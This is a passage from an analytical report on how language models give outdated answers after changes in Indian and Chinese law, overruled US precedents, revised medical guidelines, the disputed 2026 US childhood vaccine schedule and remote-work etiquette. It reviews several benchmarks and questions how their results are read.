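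Neither of the two mistakes described simply repeats the law from before 2018. Perplexity invented a "7-day cure period" for a buyer who hires somebody else to do what the seller had promised, when the amended Act requires at least 30 days' written notice. Meta AI treated as settled a 2022 Supreme Court ruling on whether the amendment applies to older contracts, although the Court had recalled the ruling in late 2024. Meta AI's answer is outdated, but it relies on a ruling made four years after the amendment.

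Perplexity searches the web for every question, so a lack of recent text can't be the whole explanation in its case. A better test of inertia would follow Huang and colleagues by first asking each assistant what the 2018 Act says. An assistant that describes the Act correctly but then decides a dispute by the old rule shows inertia, while one that can't describe the Act may not know it. *LexKairos* (2026) includes knowledge questions like this, such as which version of a statute was in force on a given date, alongside questions about cases.

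The Indian and Chinese studies seem to conflict: John and colleagues suspect that models prefer the older law, while Huang and colleagues found that they prefer the newer. Both could be true if models favour whichever version appears more often in their training text. China's Code replaced whole statutes at once and must have prompted a great deal of writing, whereas the Indian Act amended parts of a statute that courts had been applying for decades. This is a guess, since neither study counted the texts.

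### Wrong answers with high confidence

John and colleagues also asked for a confidence score from 1 to 10 with each verdict, and used it to define a high-confidence error rate:

*high-confidence error rate = (wrong answers with a confidence of 9 or 10) / (all answers)*

The rate over the 60 cases was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. It depends on both how often an assistant is wrong and how sure it sounds, and it cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. ChatGPT had the highest average confidence, at 9.4, but the lowest rate, because it made only seven mistakes.

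Meta AI got 19 cases wrong and gave all 19 a confidence of at least 9, so a user could not have relied on its confidence to spot any of its errors. Perplexity gave 9 of its 14 wrong answers a confidence that high, and ChatGPT gave 4 of its 7.

The instructions probably raised these numbers. They told each assistant to answer as a senior judge of the Supreme Court of India and to give a definitive verdict, and John and colleagues accept that this may have increased confidence. The demand for a definitive verdict also conflicted with the correct answer to the question about the recalled ruling, which was that the law was unsettled.

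The same study surveyed 380 Indian law students, 79% of whom had come across an invented case in an AI answer. Students who had seen several reported checking answers more often than those who had seen none (4.2 versus 2.8 out of 5). The survey did not ask about outdated law.

### Overruled precedents

Rules also change when a court overrules an earlier decision, as *Dobbs* did with *Roe*. Lawyers call a decision that still binds later courts "good law". *Validate Your Authority* (2026) describes how a case can lose force by degrees when a later court overrules it, criticises its reasoning, or distinguishes it (finds that it doesn't apply to different facts). Editors track these changes and add the warning flags in legal databases.

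Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested five models on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court decisions in which the later decision expressly overruled the earlier one. The models received the full text of the later decision, typically about 17,600 words, and had to name the case it overruled. The test therefore measures reading and can't show whether a model would know from training alone that a case has been overruled.

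Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly named the overruled case, or all of them if there were several, 73% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 71% of the time. The other three models scored between 1% and 33%. Some answers were incomplete, as when a model named only one of the two cases that *Payne v. Tennessee* overruled in 1991. Others were impossible, as when a model answered that a 1914 decision had overruled a case from 1925.

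Both leading models did better on recent decisions. GPT-5 was right on 82% of the overrulings since 1954, 54% of those from 1882 to 1953, and 35% of the earlier ones, of which there were only 17. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell less across the same periods, from 75% to 72% to 65%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker results on older cases to older legal language and the scarcity of old judgments in training text.

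They also asked the models directly whether the later case had overruled the earlier one, with "true", "false" and "unknown" as the options. The correct answer was always "true". GPT-5 got 75% right but answered "false" for 55 of the 236 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 42% right and answered "unknown" for 131. When the two cases were swapped, so that the correct answer was always "false", both models scored 100%. We learn little from this, because anyone can tell from the dates alone that a 1987 case can't overrule one from 1991.

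*LegalBench* (2023), a large collection of legal tasks, also includes one on overruling. It too tests reading, since the model is given a passage from a judgment and has to identify whether it overrules an earlier case.

*Large Legal Fictions* (2024) is the main source on what models know without being given the text. It asked four models from 2023, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, in which year the Supreme Court had overruled each of 279 cases, and counted only the exact year as correct. This was one of a group of tasks on the content of decisions, where the models made far more errors than on simpler questions such as which court had decided a case. Across all the Supreme Court tasks, the models did best on cases from the 1950s and 1960s and worst on the oldest and newest, which suggests that their knowledge of the law is some years behind the courts.

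The question "What year was this case overruled?" reveals the most important fact, that the case was overruled. A lawyer about to cite the case may not know that, and would ask what it stands for. A model might give the right year when asked for it, but still describe the case as good law when asked what it stands for.

The researchers also asked the models what year the Court had overruled cases that it had never overruled, and they often gave a year. Meta's Llama 2 did well on these trick questions, but largely because it tended to reject the premise of any question, sometimes denying that a real case existed.

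Legal research products can make the same mistake. Magesh and colleagues quote a false statement from Westlaw's tool that a Nebraska court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law. No state court can do that, and the Nebraska judgment did not mention the decision. A lawyer who believed the tool would have stopped relying on a case that still binds every court in the country.

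## Medical advice after guidelines are revised

Medical advice changes less neatly than statutes, whose old wording stops applying on a stated day once a legislature amends it. When an expert committee revises a clinical guideline in light of new research, it usually keeps much of the old edition, and a committee in another country may draw a different conclusion from the same research. An assistant's answer can therefore be partly outdated, for example if it names the right drug but recommends it for patients whom the new edition leaves out.

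### How a guideline changes

Most revisions begin with new trials. Researchers assess all the trials on a question together in a systematic review. Cochrane, an international organisation, specialises in these reviews and updates many of them as evidence accumulates. A panel from a professional body then weighs benefits against harms and recommends what doctors should do, often grading the strength of each recommendation.

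The Korean Society for the Study of Obesity issued guidelines in 2018, 2022 and 2024. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares the last two. Under the 2024 edition, body mass index (weight relative to height) is still part of diagnosing obesity but is no longer enough by itself. Doctors must also confirm excess body fat, for instance by measuring the waist, and then check whether it has harmed the patient's health. An assistant that diagnoses a Korean patient from body mass index alone now gives an outdated answer.

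Partial changes like this are typical. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) sorts 1,709 guideline changes into twelve types. The most common type, with 541 changes, added a recommendation where there had been none. Others changed the range of patients covered (169), a dose or schedule (152) or the strength of a recommendation (149). Only 73 replaced one recommendation with another, and 75 withdrew one. A model that misses an added recommendation gives an incomplete answer rather than an outdated one, because there was no old recommendation to repeat.

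### Cochrane verdicts that changed

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tests whether models give outdated conclusions, using the abstracts of Cochrane reviews published from 2000 to January 2024. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, turned each review's aim into a question and labeled its conclusion as supported, refuted or not enough information. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and the verdict had changed for 512 of them. Those 512 questions make up a test called MedChangeQA. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked every verdict.

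In 2011 the reviewers called for larger and better trials before they could say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019 they had concluded that antibiotics may reduce the risk, though the benefit may be small and has to be weighed against the growth of resistant bacteria. The verdict changed from "not enough information" to "supported".

Eight models answered the questions without access to outside sources and gave the old verdict between 32.0% and 40.6% of the time. Vladika and colleagues take this as a sign of "consistent reliance on outdated knowledge" in all eight.

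Those percentages are close to what guessing would produce. A model that picked one of the three possible verdicts at random would match the old one a third of the time, and on 512 questions, luck could put the figure anywhere from about 29% to 37%. Five of the eight models fall in that range. Models also don't guess evenly. The old verdict was "not enough information" for 237 of the 512 questions, so a program that always gave this reply would match the old verdict 46% of the time, more often than any of the models. A cautious model that gives no verdict when it lacks evidence therefore looks outdated by this measure.

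Another of the study's scores, recall, is a fairer guide. It is the share of questions with a given old verdict that the model labelled the same way, averaged over the three verdicts. A program that always gives the same reply scores 100% on one verdict and 0% on the other two, an average of 33.3%. Random guessing also averages 33.3% in the long run.

| Model | Gave the old verdict | Recall of old verdicts | Recall of new verdicts |
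|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.4% | 38.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral 24B | 38.7% | 37.6% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.2% | 36.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.4% | 37.1% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 40.6% | 38.6% | 35.1% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 32.0% | 35.3% | 35.7% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 37.3% | 39.8% | 34.3% |
| BioMistral 7B | 37.1% | 37.2% | 35.5% |
| Random guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Average recall was 37.6% for the old verdicts and 35.1% for the new ones. Six of the models lean towards the old verdicts, while Llama and OLMo lean towards the new. Chance can move any one score by about four points, and the eight models' results aren't independent because all of them answered the same questions. The data support a slight lean towards older verdicts in most of these models, which is a much weaker claim than the paper's.

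Vladika and colleagues also read many of the models' explanations for wrong verdicts and found that outdated references were the most common cause, with some models citing reviews more than ten years old. When a model cites a review, the reader can at least see its age. On the full set of 16,501 questions, from which the 512 come, DeepSeek V3 mentioned Cochrane in 901 answers. GPT-4o mentioned it in 2, but referred to "studies" in 13,493.

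A Cochrane verdict also describes the evidence and doesn't set a norm. A guideline panel may recommend a treatment for some patients even when the evidence is limited, so MedChangeQA tests the knowledge behind medical advice rather than the advice itself.

### Current and superseded advice side by side

Guan and colleagues tested models' medical advice directly with TempoMed-Bench, a set of 721 questions about recommendations that had changed between guidelines. They collected about 23,000 candidate papers from a free archive of medical articles, linked successive guidelines from the same organisation, and used language models to identify the changed recommendations and write the questions. Each question describes a patient, names a guideline and its year, and offers five options: the current advice, the advice it replaced, two plausible alternatives that neither edition recommends, and "I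 don't know". The models answered each question three times with the options in different orders.

| Model | Current | Superseded | Either distractor | Don't know | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.6% | 23.8% | 16.1% | 0.5% | 0% |

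This design separates old advice from other errors much better than MedChangeQA does. If GPT-5 had picked its wrong answers at random, about a third would have been the superseded option, but 84% were. The share was at least 60% even for the two smallest models in the table. Models may sometimes pick the old advice because it sounds plausible rather than because they remember it, since advice that a panel of doctors once gave probably sounds more sensible than a distractor written by a language model.

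GPT-4o chose the current advice far less often than GPT-5, but it also chose the outdated advice half as often, because it answered "I don't know" to more than a third of the questions. It would rank last in the table by correct answers alone, even though it chose outdated advice least often.

Accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the models' training cutoffs. In the test by Pęzik and colleagues, by contrast, scores on news events dropped abruptly. The difference may lie in the questions. A model cannot deduce news from after its cutoff, but it may work out a new recommendation from its general medical knowledge, especially when the right answer is one of five options. If so, multiple-choice questions understate the effect of the cutoff.

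When the question named the year of the older edition, the models' accuracy was 25% to 54% of its level on current guidance. Guan and colleagues also asked five models whether they agreed with the old and the new recommendation in each year from 2000 to 2026. Ideally, a model would agree with only the old recommendation before the year of the revision and only the new one from then on, but GPT-5 did this in under 4% of cases. This standard is harsh, because "no" was a reasonable reply to both recommendations for years before the first edition.

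Search tools did not consistently improve accuracy. Guan and colleagues connected GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 to ToolUniverse and Biomni, two systems that can look up medical papers. On current guidance, GPT-5 scored 79.7% without tools in this experiment, 85.3% with ToolUniverse and 76.6% with Biomni. GPT-4.1's score changed by about a point in either direction. The largest gain, 14 points, came on questions about old editions, where GPT-5 rose from 37.7% to 51.9%. In one failure that Guan and colleagues examined, the system found the correct guideline but also retrieved other pages through a web search, and the model answered wrongly, which they attribute to the conflict between the pages.

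### Are older findings better known because they are mentioned more often?

Both studies suggest that models are more accurate about older medical findings because those findings have had more time to spread through news stories, later papers and patient websites, and so appear more often in the training text.

Vladika and colleagues could check this for one model, OLMo 2, because its developers publish its training text. They counted how often each Cochrane review's title appears there. The average count fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest. Accuracy on the full question set also fell with the year of publication, and every year after 2016 had a lower average score than any year before it. A training cutoff in 2023 can't explain a decline that starts in 2017, but the newer questions may have been harder.

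The explanation has three problems:

- The count compares different reviews from different years. An update often keeps the title of the review it replaces, so counting titles can't show which edition's verdict is more common.
- OLMo 2, the only model whose training text they counted, was one of the two that leaned towards the newer verdicts.
- If the more frequent old advice won out, models should do well on questions about old editions, and in TempoMed-Bench they did badly.

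A narrower explanation fits the evidence better. Recent guidelines have few mentions of any kind, so models learn less about them, which would explain why accuracy declines as guidelines get newer. This doesn't imply that models favour older advice, so it is easier to reconcile with the Chinese court cases, where models favoured the newer law.

For each of the 512 questions, a researcher could count the passages in OLMo's open training text that state the old verdict and those that state the new one, then check whether the model gives the more common verdict.

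### Recognising a revision and applying it

Zeng and colleagues tested how well models update medical recommendations when given the new advice. Their benchmark, ChronoEvo, contains the 1,709 changes described above. For each change, a model received the old recommendation, its year, and supporting passages from the new edition, and had to write the updated recommendation concisely. GPT-5 then graded whether the answer recognised the revision (reflected the direction of the change), was clinically correct (consistent with the new advice), and fully applied the revision (included every clinically important part).

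Suppose an old guideline offered a drug to everyone over 65, and the new one offers it to people over 50 who have kidney disease, at half the dose. The answer "Offer the drug from age 50" reflects the change, but it would put healthy people on the drug. "Offer it from age 50 to people with kidney disease, at a lower dose" is much closer to the new guideline, though a strict grader would still mark it incomplete because it omits the exact dose.

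| Model | Recognised the revision | Clinically correct | Fully applied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| MedGemma 27B (a medical model) | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

All 14 models in the study recognised more revisions than they fully applied, with gaps of 20 to 37 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, had the smallest gap, but about 8% of its answers still conflicted with advice it had just received.

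Most of the gap consists of omissions. In the detailed analysis of Qwen3-4B, 5.9% of answers kept outdated guidance and 4.5% mixed old and new guidance in incompatible ways, while 41.5% were incomplete. Answers kept outdated guidance most often where the revision changed the strength of a recommendation (10.7%) and least often where it added a new one (3.0%). When Qwen3-4B was instructed to put the new evidence first, the share of answers with outdated guidance fell to 4.3% and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%, but full application rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%.

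The set-up probably inflates the gap, because the instructions asked for a concise answer but the grader looked for completeness. Longer recommendations were harder to apply in full. Zeng and colleagues had two physicians assess 300 answers to see how much the omissions matter. The physicians judged 144 of them incomplete, and 61 of those were also clinically incorrect. The other 83 left something out but were still consistent with the new advice. The sample deliberately included extra cases of some difficult kinds of revision, so these proportions don't apply to the whole benchmark.

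GPT-5 extracted the changes from the guidelines, verified them and graded the answers, so its errors could have affected all three stages. The physicians agreed with its grades for full application 85% of the time, and it graded somewhat more generously. When GPT-5.6 Sol regraded Qwen3-4B's answers, the gap was almost the same (31.4 points instead of 32.3). ChronoEvo also supplies the right passages every time, while a real assistant has to find the guideline and decide whether it applies to the patient.

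### The American childhood vaccine schedule

These benchmarks rest on the assumption that a newer edition from the same body replaces the older one. In the United States, the federal government and the main medical societies now disagree about which vaccines every child should have, and a court has blocked part of the government's revision.

The CDC publishes the federal vaccine schedule on the advice of a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP). The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the professional body for children's doctors, publishes its own, and for years the two largely agreed. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 ACIP members and appointed new ones. The AAP and other medical groups sued.

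| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 January 2026 | The CDC cuts the immunisations it recommends for all children from 17 to 11 |
| 16 March 2026 | A federal judge in the medical groups' lawsuit blocks the cut, sets aside the new panel's votes and bars 13 of its members |
| 29 May 2026 | President Trump orders the CDC to align its schedule with an assessment that calls for fewer vaccines |
| 10 August 2026 | A second presidential order, number 14420, recommends vaccines against 11 diseases for all children |
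| 6 October 2026 | An appeals court hears the government's challenge to part of the March ruling |
| 8 November 2026 | The deadline for proposals under the August order passes with no published result |

Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, reports that the judge, Brian Murphy, found that Kennedy had not followed a federal law requiring advisory committees to be balanced. The votes Murphy set aside included one to downgrade hepatitis B vaccination for newborns. The government appealed only the part of the ruling about the panel's members, so the January cut remains blocked whatever the appeals court decides about the panel, unless another ruling or a new, lawful revision changes that. At the hearing, Chief Judge David Barron questioned whether Murphy had explained his legal grounds for barring the members.

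CBS News' *Trump signs order directing CDC to align with assessment* describes the presidential order from May, and Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule* presents a second order, from August, as a response to a legal setback. According to Mundo Now's *Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026), the August order still recommends vaccines against measles, polio, whooping cough and eight other diseases for every child. For hepatitis A and B, rotavirus, meningococcal disease, flu, COVID-19 and RSV, it limits the recommendation to high-risk groups or leaves the decision to parents and their doctor. It also asks for measles, mumps and rubella vaccines to be given as separate injections once these are available.

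The White House says the order aims to build public confidence and give parents as much choice as possible. The AAP calls the order unscientific and dangerous and stands by its own 2026 schedule, which covers 18 diseases. More than 210 medical and health organisations signed a statement against the changes, and children's hospitals in Boston, Chicago, Houston and Seattle said they would keep to the AAP schedule.

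The position was still unsettled in mid-November 2026. The Defender, an outlet critical of vaccines, reports in *HHS Misses Deadline for Task Force Report on Safer Childhood Vaccines* that the health department was still working on its proposals a week after the deadline. The panel had not met since December 2025, and Jaxen reports in *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline* that its next meeting is scheduled for late February 2027. In a separate case, a federal judge in California has allowed a group of states to challenge the cuts, according to Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul*. It remains unclear how the August order fits with the March ruling, since the president's list is close to the one the court blocked.

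### What models would probably answer

In closed-book answers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would probably give the longer list, because their stated cutoffs both fall before the cuts. A model whose training text stopped in February 2026 might well give 11 as the number the CDC recommends, which was correct then but no longer matched the schedule in force after the ruling a few weeks later.

Judging by their stated cutoffs, GPT-6 Astra's training text ends on 30 April 2026, after the January cut and the ruling but before either presidential order. Claude Opus 5.5's ends in June, between the two orders.

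The oldest of these models may come closest to the schedule the court left in place, because its training data predates the attempt to change that schedule. A similar coincidence occurred with Wisconsin's abortion law. GPT-4o would probably still be wrong about the COVID-19 vaccine, because the CDC began narrowing its advice on it in May 2025.

A model with search could use more recent pages, but their information conflicts. News reports from January announce the cut, while the AAP's site recommends the full schedule. Official pages may also be out of date. *In Shadow of Pending Lawsuit, CDC Again Recommends COVID Vaccines* (tuzarapost, 2026), a repost from a vaccine-critical outlet, reports that the CDC's page returned to its earlier COVID-19 advice only in October, apparently to comply with the March ruling. If that is right, a model that relied on the official page during the summer could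 have repeated advice that a judge had suspended months earlier.

### Whose schedule is current?

Which rule applied to the mammogram advice that ChatGPT gave in 2023 depended on the patient's country. Knowing the country isn't enough for vaccine advice to a family in Ohio, because both the federal schedule and the AAP's apply there. The CDC can't replace the AAP's schedule, so "The AAP recommends rotavirus vaccine for all babies" is a current answer. "The CDC recommends it for all babies" was outdated between 5 January and 16 March 2026. Since then, whether it is outdated has depended on how one reads the ruling and the president's order together.

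One argument for treating the federal schedule as current is that other rules depend on it. According to UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked*, which relays reporting by The Guardian, insurers must cover a new vaccine only if the panel recommends it. If the panel doesn't recommend Moderna's new flu vaccine by the end of 2026, insurers need not pay for it until at least January 2029. In some states, pharmacists can't give a vaccine that the panel hasn't recommended. A parent who asks whether a vaccine will be free therefore needs the federal position, even if local paediatricians disagree with it.

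The case for the AAP's schedule is that a guideline's authority comes from the expertise behind it. The judge called some of Kennedy's appointees "distinctly unqualified", and the AAP's president, Andrew Racine, said that no new scientific evidence supported major changes. In NewsBreak's *Vaccine schedule overhaul could put coverage at risk, state official says*, state official Jamilia Sherls advises health systems to look to the AAP's schedules if federal guidance isn't based on evidence. The case against the AAP's schedule is that the AAP is an unelected private association, and its schedule alone doesn't require insurers to pay.

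The AAP's schedule is the better default for a parent who asks which vaccines a child should have, because it rests on an expert review that no court has faulted and the child's doctor probably follows it. Insurance depends on the federal position, and school entry depends on state law. An assistant can give the AAP's list, add that the federal government has tried to shorten its own, and date both statements. It should not treat every disputed claim as evenly. Trump and Kennedy have suggested a link between vaccines and autism, but large studies covering millions of people have found no causal link.

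A test of chatbots on this subject would have to name the issuing body and the date in each question, as TempoMed-Bench does. The question "Which vaccines does the CDC recommend for all children?" would need a different answer key in February, April and September 2026. A test that asked only which vaccines children need, and used one schedule as the key, would mark down any model that correctly reported a different one.

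## Remote and hybrid work etiquette

The etiquette of remote and hybrid work has changed a good deal since 2019, but the old norms didn't stop applying on any particular day. Colleagues and managers work out as they go whether to keep a camera on in a meeting, answer a manager's message at nine in the evening, or ask for remote work at an interview. Nobody publishes these rules, whereas American doctors and the federal government each publish a dated childhood vaccine schedule, even though they disagree.

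### Where Americans worked, 2019 to 2026

Before the pandemic, Americans worked from home on under 5% of paid days, according to HCAMag's *New study shows work from home is settling down*. SQ Magazine, a secondary compilation to use with care, gives 7% for 2019. Both credit the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes, so the figures may differ because the survey's researchers revised their baseline.

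That survey has gone out online every month since May 2020 to US residents aged 20 to 64 with some recent earnings. It asks whether they worked a full day (at least six hours) on each day of the previous week, and where. *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of paid days worked at home at about 26% in July 2026. The table gives the yearly share of full paid days worked at home, by education. The 2020 row leaves out the first months of the year, and the 2026 row covers only the months available by September.

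| Year | High school or less | One to three years of college | Four-year degree | Graduate degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 31.4% | 39.0% | 54.5% | 59.0% |
| 2021 | 23.9% | 30.1% | 40.0% | 43.6% |
| 2022 | 20.3% | 27.6% | 37.2% | 39.5% |
| 2023 | 20.1% | 25.9% | 34.8% | 36.0% |
| 2024 | 20.3% | 25.1% | 33.8% | 36.0% |
| 2025 | 20.8% | 23.9% | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| 2026 | 19.1% | 23.1% | 30.8% | 32.7% |

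Barrero and colleagues describe these figures as stabilising since about 2023. That fits the least educated group, but the share for people with a four-year degree has since fallen by another four points.

Large employers such as Amazon ordered office staff back full-time in 2025, but national rates of working from home barely changed. *Mandates vs Reality* (flexindex, 2026) reports official data showing that 34.9% of workers did some work at home in 2025, up from 33.4% in 2024. Over the same year, the survey by Barrero and colleagues found that working from home fell in three of its four education groups. The official data count anyone who did any work at home, even an hour of email, while the survey counts only full days.

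*Hybrid Work in Retreat?*, from the polling firm Gallup, reports that among people whose jobs can be done remotely, the share who split their time between home and office fell from 55% to 51% in two quarters. The shares working fully on site and fully remotely each rose by two points. HR Grapevine's *Return to office mandates are stalling* (2025) reported these changes in September 2025. By August 2026, the hybrid share was back at 54%, according to Gallup's *Hybrid Work* (2026). In Canada, by contrast, the share of employed people working mostly from home fell for the fourth year in a row, to 17.4% in May 2025, according to HCAMag's *How many workers are still working from home?*

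All of this is about where people worked, which is only a rough guide to what others expected of them. The nearest thing to a measure of expectations is a survey question about employers' plans for the year ahead. Barrero and colleagues find that these plans stay between 1.3 and 1.5 days a week at home and have matched actual practice since mid-2022. Employees who have worked from home would like about half a day a week more than they get.

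### Cameras and evening messages

Neither Barrero and colleagues' report nor Gallup's has figures on cameras, evening messages or interview questions, so what follows on these is mostly reasoning.

In 2019 most office meetings took place in a room, and most staff had no camera rule to follow. By the end of 2021 people had published a lot of advice on video calls, much of it for meetings with everybody at home. A meeting in 2026 may have six people round a table and two on a screen. The older advice doesn't cover whether the six should also open their laptops and appear as separate faces. A model that repeats that advice gives an incomplete answer for this meeting, though calling it outdated would be a stretch.

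Norms about evening messages differ from other remote-work norms because some countries have passed laws about them. France has required larger firms to negotiate over a "right to disconnect" since January 2017. Australia gave employees of all but small businesses a right to ignore unreasonable contact outside working hours in August 2024, and extended it to small businesses a year later. The advice "you always have to answer your boss" therefore became outdated in Sydney on a known date. No federal law in the United States gives employees this right, so whether they have to reply depends largely on their manager.

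### Looking for a date

It can be easy to show that an answer about a single employer is outdated. Amazon asked its corporate staff to come in three days a week from 2023 and five from January 2025, so an assistant that tells an applicant in 2026 to expect three days is describing the old policy.

A question that names no employer is much harder. Suppose a tester calls working from home "normal" for people with a four-year degree if they do at least a third of their paid days there. By the yearly figures above, the norm held in 2024 (33.8%) and lapsed in 2025 (33.2%). With a cutoff of 36%, it lapsed in 2023, and with a cutoff of 30%, it still holds. The date it lapsed depends on the tester's cutoff, and nothing in the data supports one cutoff over another.

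The data are also too noisy to show a turning point. In the monthly series from *Work from Home Rate* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2026), the share for all workers was 27.3% in December 2025, 24.5% in January and 26.9% in March. Those swings are larger than most yearly changes since 2022.

Whether it is normal to work from home depends on which workers are counted. Gallup's figures for August 2026 imply that 79% of people in remote-capable jobs work at home at least some of the time, while Barrero and colleagues find that 62% of all full-time employees never do. Both can be right, because many jobs can't be done from home. There is no simple split by age either, since workers in their fifties and sixties are more likely than younger ones to be fully on site and also more likely to be fully remote.

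Most people follow hybrid work rules that are specific to their workplace and that they didn't write. Gallup found in May 2025 that only 11% of employees were in teams that set their hybrid policy together.

### Should she ask for a fully remote job?

In August 2026 a woman with a four-year degree has an interview for an office job. The advert doesn't mention remote work. She asks an assistant, with no web search, whether to request a fully remote arrangement. The recent figures depend heavily on who is being counted:

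| Group | Fully remote | Source |
|---|---|---|
| New job postings, early 2026 | 4% | Robert Half, via SQ Magazine |
| All full-time employees, year to August 2026 | 12% | Barrero and colleagues |
| Employees in remote-capable jobs, August 2026 | 25% | Gallup |

The share is far higher in the technology industry, where nearly half of remote-capable staff work fully remotely, according to Workplace Insight's *In spite of some headlines, hybrid working is not in decline*. More people also want fully remote work than have it. In November 2025, 33% of people in remote-capable jobs told Gallup they would prefer to be fully remote.

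A model whose training text ended in 2019 would probably treat her request as a rare favour and advise her to wait for an offer before raising it. A model whose text ended in 2021 would probably treat it as an ordinary question. The first model would underestimate the share of days worked at home, putting it at 7% or less when it is now about 26%. The second would overestimate the share for people with her education, putting it at 40% when it is now about 31%.

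By that measure the 2021 model is closer. But she asked about a fully remote job, and few new postings offer one, so the 2019 model's cautious answer might serve her better. That answer would be right for a poor reason, as GPT-4o's may be about the childhood vaccine schedule. A good answer in 2026 would suggest that she find out how the team works now and ask how many days it expects in the office. It would add that fully remote work is a big request unless the advert offers it or it is common in the firm's industry.

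Both predictions are guesses based on dates. A model with a 2021 cutoff also trained on decades of older career advice, which may outweigh a year and a half of writing about the pandemic. Newer models trained on text from before, during and after the pandemic, and a page of interview tips from 2021 rarely shows that its advice was specific to that year.

### Do models favour remote work?

No published study seems to check whether a model's workplace or career advice reflects an earlier period. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) defines "temporal bias" as the result of training on a fixed snapshot of text and lists obsolete social attitudes among its effects, but it doesn't measure the risk.

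The nearest experiment is *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models in twelve languages on pairs of opposing claims about work. One pair was "Remote Work is more productive than Office Work" and "Office Work is more productive than Remote Work". For each claim, the models chose one of four options, from strong agreement (+2) to strong disagreement (−2). The researchers reversed the sign of the score for the claim favouring the office, then averaged the two scores. A model that agrees with the first claim and disagrees with the second scores +1, and one that disagrees with both scores 0.

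All ten models leaned towards remote work, with averages from +0.34 to +0.94. Several did so mostly because they rejected the claim about offices. Claude Sonnet 4 scored +0.89 on the half about offices and only +0.26 on the half about remote work. GLM-4.7 Flash had the lowest average and gave no clear view 55% of the time.

Guey and colleagues suggest that this preference comes from a left-of-centre lean that other researchers have found in chatbots. It could also be left over from 2020 and 2021, when the web was full of articles about how well remote work was going, but another result from the study counts against that explanation. All ten models also preferred a four-day week to a five-day one, and the four-day week has never been the usual arrangement, so they can't have picked it up as the custom of an earlier year. A general lean towards flexible work would explain both preferences.

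The experiment can't show whether a model's answers depend on the period its training text comes from, because all ten models were recent releases. A better test would compare answers to the same questions from models that differ only in the year their training text ends, like the twelve that Drinkall and colleagues built. It should also include questions about conduct, because a model that agrees remote work is productive may not advise a nervous applicant to ask for it.

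### The reasonable person and past majorities

Judges often have to decide what a "reasonable person" would do or understand. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) proposes asking language models to play ordinary people and using their answers as a cheap check on a judge's intuition. It also gives the fullest argument for why such answers might be out of date.

A model trained to predict text tends to reproduce common patterns over rare ones, and post-training moves it further towards what most people like. Arbel calls this a "majoritarian bent", and it makes a model a plausible stand-in for the public. But public opinion keeps changing after the training text ends, and Arbel warns of a "democratic lag" in which models "reflect past majorities, not present ones". He asks whether a court in 2025 should rely on a model trained before the pandemic.

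His experiments don't test this. They repeat three published studies of people, using nearly 10,000 simulated judgments from recent models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5:

- **Negligence.** People judged someone who had skipped a safety precaution. Being told that 90% of others took it, instead of 10%, raised their blame by 4.98 points on a 21-point scale. A cheaper precaution raised it by only 1.1, which could be chance. The models put the two factors in the same order but reacted more strongly, by 9.71 and 4.41 points.
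- **Consent.** People thought a shop clerk's lie about reward points mattered more to the customer than a lie about what the product was, yet they saw more consent after the lie about points. Seven of eight models showed each half of this pattern.
- **Hidden fees.** All eight models rated a fee buried in the fine print as more enforceable than agreed to, and more agreed to than fair, as members of the public had.

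Arbel did not vary the training cutoff or the date of the human answers. The three human studies appeared in 2020 and 2021, and he did not survey anyone again in 2025. If public opinion had shifted in between, a model that reflected 2020 opinion would have scored better on his test than one that reflected 2025 opinion. The close match shows that models can reproduce the pattern of judgments people made around 2020 and 2021, but not whether people still make those judgments.

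The negligence result matters most for office manners. Models gave great weight to what most people do, about twice as much as people gave it, but the question stated how common the behavior was. A user who asks whether it is rude to keep a camera off usually doesn't say how many people do, so the model has to rely on its training text. If that text is several years old, the model's judgment may be out of date. This is an inference, but it suggests that users can guard against the problem by including the current practice in the question ("most of my team keep theirs off").

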